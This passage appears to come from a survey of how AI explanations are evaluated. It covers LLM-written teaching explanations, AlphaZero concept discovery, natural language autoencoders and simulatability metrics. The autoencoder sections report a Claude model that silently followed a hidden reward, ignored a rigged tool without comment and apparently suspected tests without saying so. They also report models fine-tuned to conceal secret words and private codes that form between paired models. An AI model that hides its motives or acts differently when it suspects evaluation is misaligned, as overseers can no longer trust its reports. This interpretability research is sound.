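In these experiments on games and sorting, experts wrote templates that turned each learned rule into English. Muggleton and colleagues tried to automate this work in a 2025 trial whose subtitle gives away the result: *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Yet Suffice for Teaching Humans Active Learning Strategy*. (An LLM is a large language model.)

The task was to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. Participants had to choose the first test, and the best choice is the one that comes closest to dividing the possible faults in half. If *p* is the share of possible faults in the smaller part, a test provides

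−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. With eight possible faults, a test that divides them four and four is worth 1 bit, and one that divides them one and seven is worth about 0.54. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the best available test in each problem earned 1.

They produced the explanations as follows.

1. A logic-learning system learned the strategy as a series of short programs.
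2. Language models specialized in code described the programs in English.
3. A reasoning model condensed these descriptions into one explanation.
4. Three language models scored the explanations on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail.
5. The researchers chose an explanation for each of three lessons from the top-scoring quarter.

The scores were already unreliable at this stage. For one lesson, the researchers had to reject other high-scoring explanations that were seriously wrong because they ignored the circuit's structure. The judges also preferred text from this process to the experts' templates from the earlier work on games and sorting, even though people had learned from those templates.

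The trial had 144 participants after exclusions. Forty learned from practice alone, 62 also got the generated explanations, and 42 got short explanations by experts. All trained on circuits and then solved 15 problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any kind of problem (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). The trial could have missed a small benefit, because comparing 40 people with 62 gives only about a 70% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

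The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. In this subgroup, the experts' explanations raised scores on circuits by about one standard deviation compared with either practice alone or the generated explanations. The generated explanations again did no better than practice alone. These are exploratory results from one of several ways of dividing the participants. The first problem seems to have come after the lessons, so the explanations may have affected who was in the subgroup.

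Muggleton and colleagues attribute the mismatch between ratings and learning to length. The experts' texts were brief and focused on the main decision rule, while the generated ones were well organized but wordy. A judge looking for depth and detail has no reason to penalize wordiness, but a learner has to keep the whole text in mind. The trial used models that are now old, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and current ones might write better lessons.

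### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

The strategies in these experiments were new to the participants, but other people already knew them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach experts something that no person knew. AlphaZero became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that explores how the game might continue. Unlike Metagol, it does not produce a list of rules that can be shown to people.

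Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that it corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To find one, they take a position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero chose with an inferior line from its search. They then look for a vector *v* that gives the chosen line the higher score at every step:

minimize ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*

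Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations at step *t* for the chosen line and the inferior line. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*. Keeping this sum small pushes most entries to zero, which discards irrelevant information.

Suppose the network had only two activations per position. Along the chosen line they are (3, 1) and then (4, 1), and along the inferior line they are (1, 1) and then (2, 1). Only the first activation distinguishes the lines. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) both satisfy the inequalities, but (1, 0) has the smaller sum, so it is the better candidate. (A vector of zeros also satisfies them, so the search has to exclude it.)

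The researchers reverse the inequality when a plan is meant to prevent something. They also add inferior lines that branch off later, because more comparisons leave fewer vectors that fit by chance.

The researchers searched where new knowledge seemed most likely. They took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one slightly stronger, preferred different moves. They also focused on two layers of the network where activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than activations from grandmasters' games. One of these layers had 8,269 such directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'.

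### A student network as a filter

A vector that fits one position may be meaningless in others. So for each candidate vector, Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which it favored AlphaZero's chosen line, and tested whether a student network could learn from them.

AlphaZero's developers had saved copies of the network throughout its training. The student was the latest copy that agreed with the finished AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test positions. It could play chess but had not yet learned the concept. The researchers trained it on some of the concept's positions until its move probabilities came closer to AlphaZero's, and then measured how often the two chose the same move in the remaining positions. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because a weak player can learn something from almost any of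 a much stronger player's moves.

In the examples that Schut and colleagues present, students trained on a concept's positions learned it faster than students trained on random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of positions brought a student to a level that AlphaZero took between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training to reach. This stage of selection eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

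Students that trained on a concept improved more even on random positions than students that trained on random positions. The selected positions may therefore be better chess lessons in general, rather than lessons in a particular concept. Testing students on a concept they didn't train on would show how specific the lessons are.

A second filter tested novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from those in human games. They kept a concept only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was more accurate no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates. Even a perfect result with people would therefore be little evidence about vectors that have not passed such filters.

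A student network may also learn in ways that people cannot. This student is an earlier version of its teacher, and subliminal learning works mainly between models that start from the same weights. Schut and colleagues caution in an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), that teaching a network may differ from teaching a person.

### Lessons for four grandmasters

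Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human study. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage:

1. The player looked for the best continuation in each position.
2. The player saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's continuations.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third stages at random.

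| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Agreement with AlphaZero rose from 25% to 47%, which closes about 29% of the gap to perfect agreement. (The published gain for the fourth player is 6%, apparently because it assumes 16 puzzles at both stages.)

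Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their other figures do not fit such a small error. Performance improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Even the least variable set of changes that fits these numbers (five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three zeros and two losses of one) has a standard error of about 0.32. The average gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, which is still evidence of improvement, but much weaker evidence than the published error implies.

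The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot rule out practice effects. By the third stage, the players had warmed up and seen many examples of the kind of answer AlphaZero gives. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have primed players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. They consider this less likely for elite players, who look for such moves anyway. But the first player's rise from 0 to 5 would be unsurprising if that player had mainly learned to distrust the natural move.

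The test with human players lacked the control used for the student network. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions, but players of this strength are scarce. Since each player studied different concepts, it would have been easier to have each one also solve puzzles at the end for a concept that only another player had studied. If scores had risen just as much on those puzzles, that would have shown that the lessons taught something general.

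### Skill without a stated explanation

The grandmasters never received a name or description for any concept. Schut and colleagues taught by example partly because generated descriptions can be wrong, and their method does not produce descriptions. But the examples are raw data from the target, so, as with the poems pasted into a prompt, success shows that people can learn something from them but not that anyone can say what it is.

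Two puzzles for one of the concepts illustrate the problem. In the first, the grandmaster moves a bishop to a natural square in the center. AlphaZero moves the bishop further, which draws a pawn forward to attack it, and only then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which later lets White give up the queen and still come out ahead. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice five moves later.

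Schut and colleagues describe the concept, with reservations, as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They concede that the connection between the two puzzles may not be clear. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it. Few players would find either move from the description alone, because it would fit many good chess plans.

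The researchers also drew a graph of how the new concept relates to familiar ones, such as control of space. The graph gives hints about what the concept means, but they did not test whether these hints help anyone play better.

A follow-up to this study could test whether a written explanation transfers what a grandmaster learned. A grandmaster who had learned from the examples would write down the idea, and another would read only that text before solving the puzzles. A text about a different concept would serve as the control. If the second player improved only with the right text, the description would contain the knowledge. If no text helped, the first player might still have gained the skill, but there would be no explanation to evaluate.

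Even people who are told a rule may improve without being able to repeat it. In the Island Game, Ai and colleagues collected 37 written accounts of two-move wins from crowdworkers who had seen explanations, and rated only two as high quality. They asked mainly about moves that participants had gotten wrong or hesitated over, so participants' overall understanding was probably better.

### Failures that come from the learner

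The rule for three-move wins was correct, but people got worse after reading it. Judging the explanation by their scores alone would have meant rejecting an accurate account of how the program plays. People can fail to use a correct explanation for many reasons, such as limited memory, too little time or not knowing the notation.

Schut and colleagues list overthinking among the factors that may have affected the grandmasters. Their 2023 version also describes players who mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. A player who does this has found the idea but misjudged its value, and gets the same score as one who never saw the move.

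Having a computer follow an explanation can help show whether the explanation is false or the learner is struggling to use it. This is easy for logical rules. If a program that follows the three-move rule wins but people who read the rule lose, the rule works and people have trouble using it. A language model could follow an explanation written in English, though it might fill gaps in the text from its own knowledge.

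Another way is to check comprehension before the main test by having participants apply the explanation to simple cases where its implications are obvious. If those who pass still disagree with the target on harder cases, the explanation is more likely to be at fault. The chess study could not include this check because the players had no statement to apply. For the two concepts on which scores fell, four puzzles before a lesson and four after it are too few to tell whether the vector was meaningless, the later puzzles were harder, or the player was tired.

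## Text explanations turned back into internal states

Schut and colleagues found concepts as vectors in AlphaZero's activations but had no reliable way to put them into words. Natural language autoencoders are an attempt to do this for language models. One copy of a model describes an activation in English, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must contain much of the same information. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and used it to examine a Claude model before its release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

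### The round trip

1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation *h* at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. A copy of the target, the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activation takes the place of one word's embedding in that prompt. The verbalizer writes a description *z* of four or five short passages.
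3. A second copy, the reconstructor, ends at the layer that *h* came from. It reads *z* and outputs a vector ĥ(*z*), its guess at *h*.

Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared distance between the original and the guess:

L = E‖*h* − ĥ(*z*)‖²

The average E covers activations from a large body of text and the descriptions the verbalizer writes for them. The reconstructor learns to predict *h* by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

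Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L ÷ E‖*h* − h̄‖²

This is the share of the gap closed, where the score is squared error and the starting point is always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average has an error of 0.8 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.2, the fraction is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75.

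This objective does not require readable English. When training started from plain copies of the target, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first fine-tune both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text snippet. This warm start alone brings the fraction of variance explained to about 0.3 or 0.4. During the reinforcement learning that follows, a KL divergence penalty keeps the verbalizer's word probabilities close to their values after the warm start, which discourages it from developing its own language. The finished systems for three Claude models explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

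The reconstructor outputs a vector, so this test transfers an internal state from one copy to the other rather than a behavior such as flattery or rhyming. The reconstructor has also learned to read this particular verbalizer's descriptions, so a high score shows only that the text carries information to a system trained to read it.

### Editing a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also examined the explanations outside the round trip, using the couplet from Anthropic's earlier work on planning. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude Opus 4.6 continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." At the line break, before the model writes the second line, the verbalizer's description already mentions a rabbit several times. The description also includes a quoted heading, "Foolish poetry!", that is not in the prompt.

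The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two vectors:

Δ = ĥ(edited description) − ĥ(original description)

They then steered the target with this difference, at the line break only:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

The strength α is relative to the size of the activation. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers estimate that the edit works about half the time. Completely replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 at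 a layer where earlier research had located the plan.

Editing the explanation is a stronger test than the round trip because it can fail in more ways. The verbalizer and the reconstructor were trained together, so they could pass the round trip with any code they shared, even one in which "rabbit" meant a comma. But with that code, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" would not make the target write about a mouse. The edit tests whether a word's ordinary meaning predicts what the target will do, and training the pair did not change the target's weights.

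But the edit tests the reconstructor more directly than it tests the verbalizer. Swapping "rabbit" for "mouse" in almost any text about a rabbit might produce a similar difference vector, whether or not the text described this activation. A useful control would make the same swap in a description of an unrelated passage. If the resulting vector changed the rhyme just as often, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can turn "mouse" into a direction that changes the rhyme, but it would provide little evidence about whether the verbalizer had detected a plan in the activation.

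The word "mouse" also appears in both the edit and the output, so the vector might just promote that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asks Opus for a random odd number, while the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. Opus nearly always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to state that even numbers are penalized, then steered Opus with the difference at a single token of the system prompt. This increased odd answers more than a random vector did, even though the edit only replaced the idea of reward with that of penalty. However, small changes to the prompt alter how often Opus gives even numbers, and the original behavior does not replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

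### Identifying a state without explaining it

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description that makes two claims: the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. Replacing the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the reconstruction score only as far as the new words moved the rebuilt vector, whether or not the new claim was true.

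Their other example is a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers had already shown that Claude uses an internal representation of Texas to answer it, by replacing that representation with one of California, which made the model answer "Sacramento". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but a reader can learn how Texas figures in the answer only from the first. If a reconstructor recovered only Texas from each phrase, the two would score equally.

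Šekrst and Geld accept the rabbit result but attribute it to the steering. In their view, "mouse" selects a different region of activation space, and only the target's behavior shows what a state in that region does. They also propose a weaker reading of the reward experiment, in which the edited vector acts on the model much as a prompt about penalties would. On that reading, the result shows that the state affects the choice but not that it is a belief.

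The objection holds for the reconstruction score. How often descriptions go wrong in this way is a separate empirical question that edits to the descriptions can help answer. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing one claim about what a state does and running the text through the reconstructor again. If the vector does not change, the score does not support that claim. If it does change, researchers can steer the target with the difference between the two vectors and check whether it behaves as the claim implies.

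### What the inventors checked

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree with much of this. They warn that the descriptions contain many false details, and recommend reading them for recurring themes and treating them as hypotheses to confirm by other means. The public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is worded less cautiously, and its subtitle refers to turning Claude's thoughts into text.

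In two of their case studies, other evidence confirmed the hypothesis:

- **Replies in the wrong language.** An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.
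- **An ignored tool.** Opus used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491, and it reported 491 without comment. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, also found the precomputed answer.

They also looked for signs that Opus suspects a test without mentioning it. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the descriptions showed this suspicion. This flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, and steering the model toward or away from the idea of a test raised or lowered it accordingly.

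Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is in a test. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that registers artificial phrasing or benchmark formatting would respond to these manipulations in the same way. The checks therefore support the claim that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but leave open whether "suspicion" is the right word for it. The advice to confirm everything by other means is hard to follow here, because other means are scarcest for hidden goals and deception.

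### True and false claims within one description

Claims about the target's input text are easier to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time. On average, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell which individual claims to trust.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) used a language model to replace one specific claim at a time with a false alternative, instead of deleting it. The verbalizer and reconstructor were ones Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing a claim made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because the reconstructor is not very sensitive. A related check recovered topics known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. An earlier choice of editing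 model often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made the reconstruction look about seven times as dependent on single claims.

Larger changes show what the score does depend on. In the table, 0 is the level of chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask function words, such as "the" | 0.72 |
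| Substitute synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

The score depends mostly on the description's general meaning. A description probably expresses its theme in several places, so one wrong detail hardly changes the score. Many details also seem to be missing from the activation, since a simple decoder could recover few of them, so the verbalizer would have to fill in plausible ones.

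The paraphrase result suggests that the released pair has no private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French lowered reconstruction quality only slightly. But such codes can develop. Dingeto trained small models on invented stories whose facts were all known, and all five standard training runs produced them. In one story Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the description placed her at a market with a mirror. The description still scored 0.94, and replacing either "market" or "mirror" with another wrong word lowered the score, so the reconstructor was relying on both false words.

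Dingeto detected the coded words by swapping in a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions. The share of coded words that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. The same swap would be a sensible routine check for any natural language autoencoder.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether a description that identifies an activation can also separate truth from falsehood. The reconstructor turned each description back into a vector, and the test picked the description whose vector was closest to the real activation. It picked the correct description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim falsified, it picked the correct one only 60.2% of the time in 35 comparisons, with a standard error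 of 6.7 points, which is compatible with guessing.

This fits the distinction Šekrst and Geld draw, but the test assumes that the verbalizer's own description is true. If a claim was already false before Denamganaï altered it to make it false, the judge had to choose between two false accounts, and a result near 50% would not be surprising. The claims were also only about the conversation, so the experiment did not test claims about what an internal state does.

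False claims are common. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the pairs that Anthropic released for four open models. For every pair, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. Yet a model that read only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A mostly false description can still be useful because its errors tend to be close to the truth. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, a verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentions, but the name still indicates the right country and period.

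Better reconstruction does not remove these errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant over training. When Lek and colleagues retrained pairs for three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) replaced the warm-start summaries with deliberately false ones. The resulting pair explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal pair, although a judge rated 99.3% of its claims as implausible. The false summaries usually still quoted the last words of the text correctly, which may account for much of the result. A pair trained on only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which deals with the last token, reached 67%.

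Directly rewarding accuracy helps if done sparingly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a judge reward true claims and penalize false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Doing it only for a short phase at the end of training made the claims considerably more accurate without much loss of detail.

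### Descriptions that quote the source

A verbalizer could also succeed through leakage, by repeating the text that produced the activation. The reconstructor is nearly a copy of the target, so it could recompute the state from the same words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some quotation but argue that the verbalizer can't rely on it entirely, because descriptions must be under 500 tokens and many of the source texts are longer.

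Bazzani and Mossing found much more quotation in a variant for Qwen3-8B whose verbalizer sees the activations at 12 consecutive tokens instead of one. On average, its descriptions copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. To measure how much copying alone could explain, they trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description. It explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the variant with its full descriptions. Most of the variant's score could therefore come from quoting the text rather than interpreting the activations.

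It was important to train a reconstructor for the quotation because the released Qwen2.5 reconstructor was trained on descriptions, not raw text. When Dingeto gave that reconstructor the source text, it scored only 0.27, against 0.84 for the description. The low score therefore understates what copying can achieve.

Bazzani and Mossing do not currently consider quotation a major problem, because the variant did about as well as the ordinary version on most of their other tests. One of these tests also shows that descriptions contain more than quotations. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer an author's native language or age group, or the period when a book was written. Under almost every wording of the question, it did better with the ordinary version's descriptions of a few activations than with the text itself, an advantage that quotations from the text could hardly have given it.

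### Reuse on fine-tuned models

Many questions about safety concern what fine-tuning has changed, but training a new pair for every fine-tuned version of a model would take a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mentioned good transfer between versions but did not study it carefully. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied the four released pairs to models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, using 20 fine-tuned versions of each original model. The table shows the average change in the fraction of variance explained, compared with the original model.

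| Original model | Prompts about the secret word | Neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.31 | −0.08 |

Light fine-tuning did little harm except in Llama, where the activations also moved furthest from those of the original model. But the pair for Qwen2.5-7B became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been heavily retrained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) offers a possible way around these limits by training small adapters that convert other models' activations into a form the unchanged Qwen pair can use, with only a modest loss in reconstruction.

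The score can stay stable even if the descriptions omit what fine-tuning changed, because the general topic of a text can dominate it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. For most of the models, some descriptions named the secret word, even though the prompts were unrelated to it. Checking each model's descriptions for the other models' secret words was a good control. "Book" appeared for nearly every model, so finding it was weak evidence, but most of the other words were specific to the right model.

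Broader changes were harder to detect. The researchers tested three models that fine-tuning on narrow bad advice, such as risky financial tips, had caused to misbehave more generally. An auditing agent that read the descriptions averaged 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 5 for identifying what the fine-tuning had done. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80, and one that used an existing method for comparing activations scored 3.55. The descriptions typically opened with the genre of the text and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing, so the agent tended to treat the genre as the main finding.

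## Tests by prediction

Someone auditing a model for dangerous behavior usually wants to know what the model will do, not to reproduce the behavior in a second model. A prediction test suits this purpose because the recipient only has to predict how the target would respond.

### Accuracy gains and leaked answers

Accuracy alone reveals little about an explanation, because many responses are easy to guess. If the target answers 90% of a set of simple questions correctly, anyone who knows the answers can predict it 90% of the time. The basic measure is therefore the simulatability gain:

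gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

This measure has a loophole when the recipient has to predict the very answer that the explanation is about. "I chose B because B fits best" lets anyone predict B without learning why the target chose it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction. Their recipient was T5, an early language model from Google, which they trained to predict another model's answers. During training they sometimes hid the question or the explanation, so that T5 could also work from only one of them. An explanation counts as leaking if T5 can predict the answer from it without seeing the question. The leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score averages the gains in the two groups:

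LAS = ½ × (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking explanations)

Suppose a recipient predicts a model's answers to 100 questions, and 80 of the explanations leak.

| Explanations | Questions | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 | 76 | +35 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 86 | +26 |

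The raw gain of 26 points comes entirely from explanations that give away the answer. The other explanations made predictions slightly worse. The adjusted score is ½ × (35 − 10) = 12.5 points.

Even that may be too generous, because the adjustment reduces the weight of the leaking group but doesn't remove the effect of leakage within it. The adjustment can also make the score noisy. In one dataset, about 97% of the explanations people wrote for their own answers leaked, so the remaining 3% would determine half the score.

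Still, the adjustment can change which explanations look best. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, T5 predicted one explaining model's answers 92.3% of the time and people's answers 90.1% of the time. The adjusted score was −1.3 for the model's explanations, indistinguishable from zero, and 14.7 for the human ones. Hase and colleagues do not consider leakage a flaw in itself, since good explanations often reveal the answer. But when they asked crowdworkers to rate explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

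### Predicting answers to other questions

Another way to deal with leakage is to test the recipient on different questions from the one the target explained. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. In one of its examples, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly would not be hard to find, so its explanation gave a false impression of the model even though it was sensible.

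Language models wrote ten related questions for each explanation of this kind. Annotators then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and the researchers dropped the questions for which it didn't. They scored the rest in two ways:

precision = share of the remaining questions on which the implied answer matches the target's answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of the remaining questions

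If three questions remain and the target gives the implied answer to two of them, precision is 67%. If the similarities between the three pairs of questions are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, their mean is 0.3 and generality is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. "All birds can fly" has implications for many different questions, so it is more general than "eagles can fly", but also more likely to be wrong about some of them.

On yes/no questions that required several facts, precision was between 77% and 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It hardly differed between chains of thought and post-hoc explanations, which a model writes after answering. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more accurate.

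A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a reader who saw no explanation might also predict many yes/no answers correctly. Later studies usually combine Chen and colleagues' follow-up questions with the older method of comparing predictions made with and without an explanation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their questions came mostly from tables of real data. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why, and a predictor would then guess its verdict on a real patient who differed in at most two characteristics. They reported the share of the gap closed, with perfect prediction as the target:

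normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Across the 18 models, the models' explanations of their own answers closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. They helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

*From Plausible to Actionable* is more skeptical that such explanations come from introspection. It also notes that a model may answer the same question differently on different runs, and argues that tests should allow for this. Mayne and colleagues collected one answer per question. If a target changes its answer one time in ten, even a perfect explanation can't raise prediction accuracy to 100%, so part of the remaining gap may come from randomness.

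Some explanations were badly misleading. For 6% to 15% of the questions, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

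### Six kinds of explanation for the same answers

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth, compares several kinds of explanation in one experiment. The target models, small versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passage didn't answer. The researchers formed 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same passage. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, predicted a target's answer to one question from its answer to the other, with and without an explanation.

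The targets produced two kinds of explanation, chains of thought and post-hoc explanations. The other four kinds started from an attribution method, which changes parts of the passage and measures how the answer changes. The researchers put the most important sentence, the most important word or both into a fixed template, or had a language model rewrite these findings as a fluent sentence. The table shows how many percentage points each kind added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the target's answer.

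| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Fluent rewrite | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Neither fluency nor extra information increased the gain. The template with both a sentence and a word contains everything in the sentence template, but it produced a smaller gain for every target. The choice of judge also made a large difference. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as judge, the gain fell from 24.0 to 17.9 points for Llama's chains of thought and from 16.9 to 3.9 points for its most important sentences.

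These gains may also come partly from facts the judge was missing. The judge's prompts, as printed in the paper, contain the questions, the target's answer and the explanation, but not the passage. If the judge never saw the passage, an explanation that quotes it supplies facts the judge needs for the second question, whether or not those facts affected the target's first answer. A randomly chosen sentence added 4.5 points for Llama. The most important sentence added far more, so the selection mattered too, though the selected sentences might also be more useful for the second question.

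One of the paper's examples shows how this could happen. The second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The target's chain of thought about the first question happens to mention that the passage contains no such office, only an Office of Western Medicine. After reading this, the judge changed its prediction from 1890 to "not answerable", which was correct. Asking a different question did not prevent leakage here, because the chain of thought also contained what the judge needed to answer the second question.

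### Information about the task or about the target

Llama's reasoning was about three-quarters as useful for predicting the other two models as for predicting Llama. But this comparison changes the model being predicted as well as whether the reasoning is that model's own, and some models may be easier to predict than others. Each row of this table gives a cleaner comparison by keeping the predicted model fixed and changing where the reasoning comes from.

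| Predicted model | Llama's reasoning | Mistral's reasoning | Qwen's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Mistral | 16.3 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| Qwen | 20.1 | 21.8 | 22.3 |

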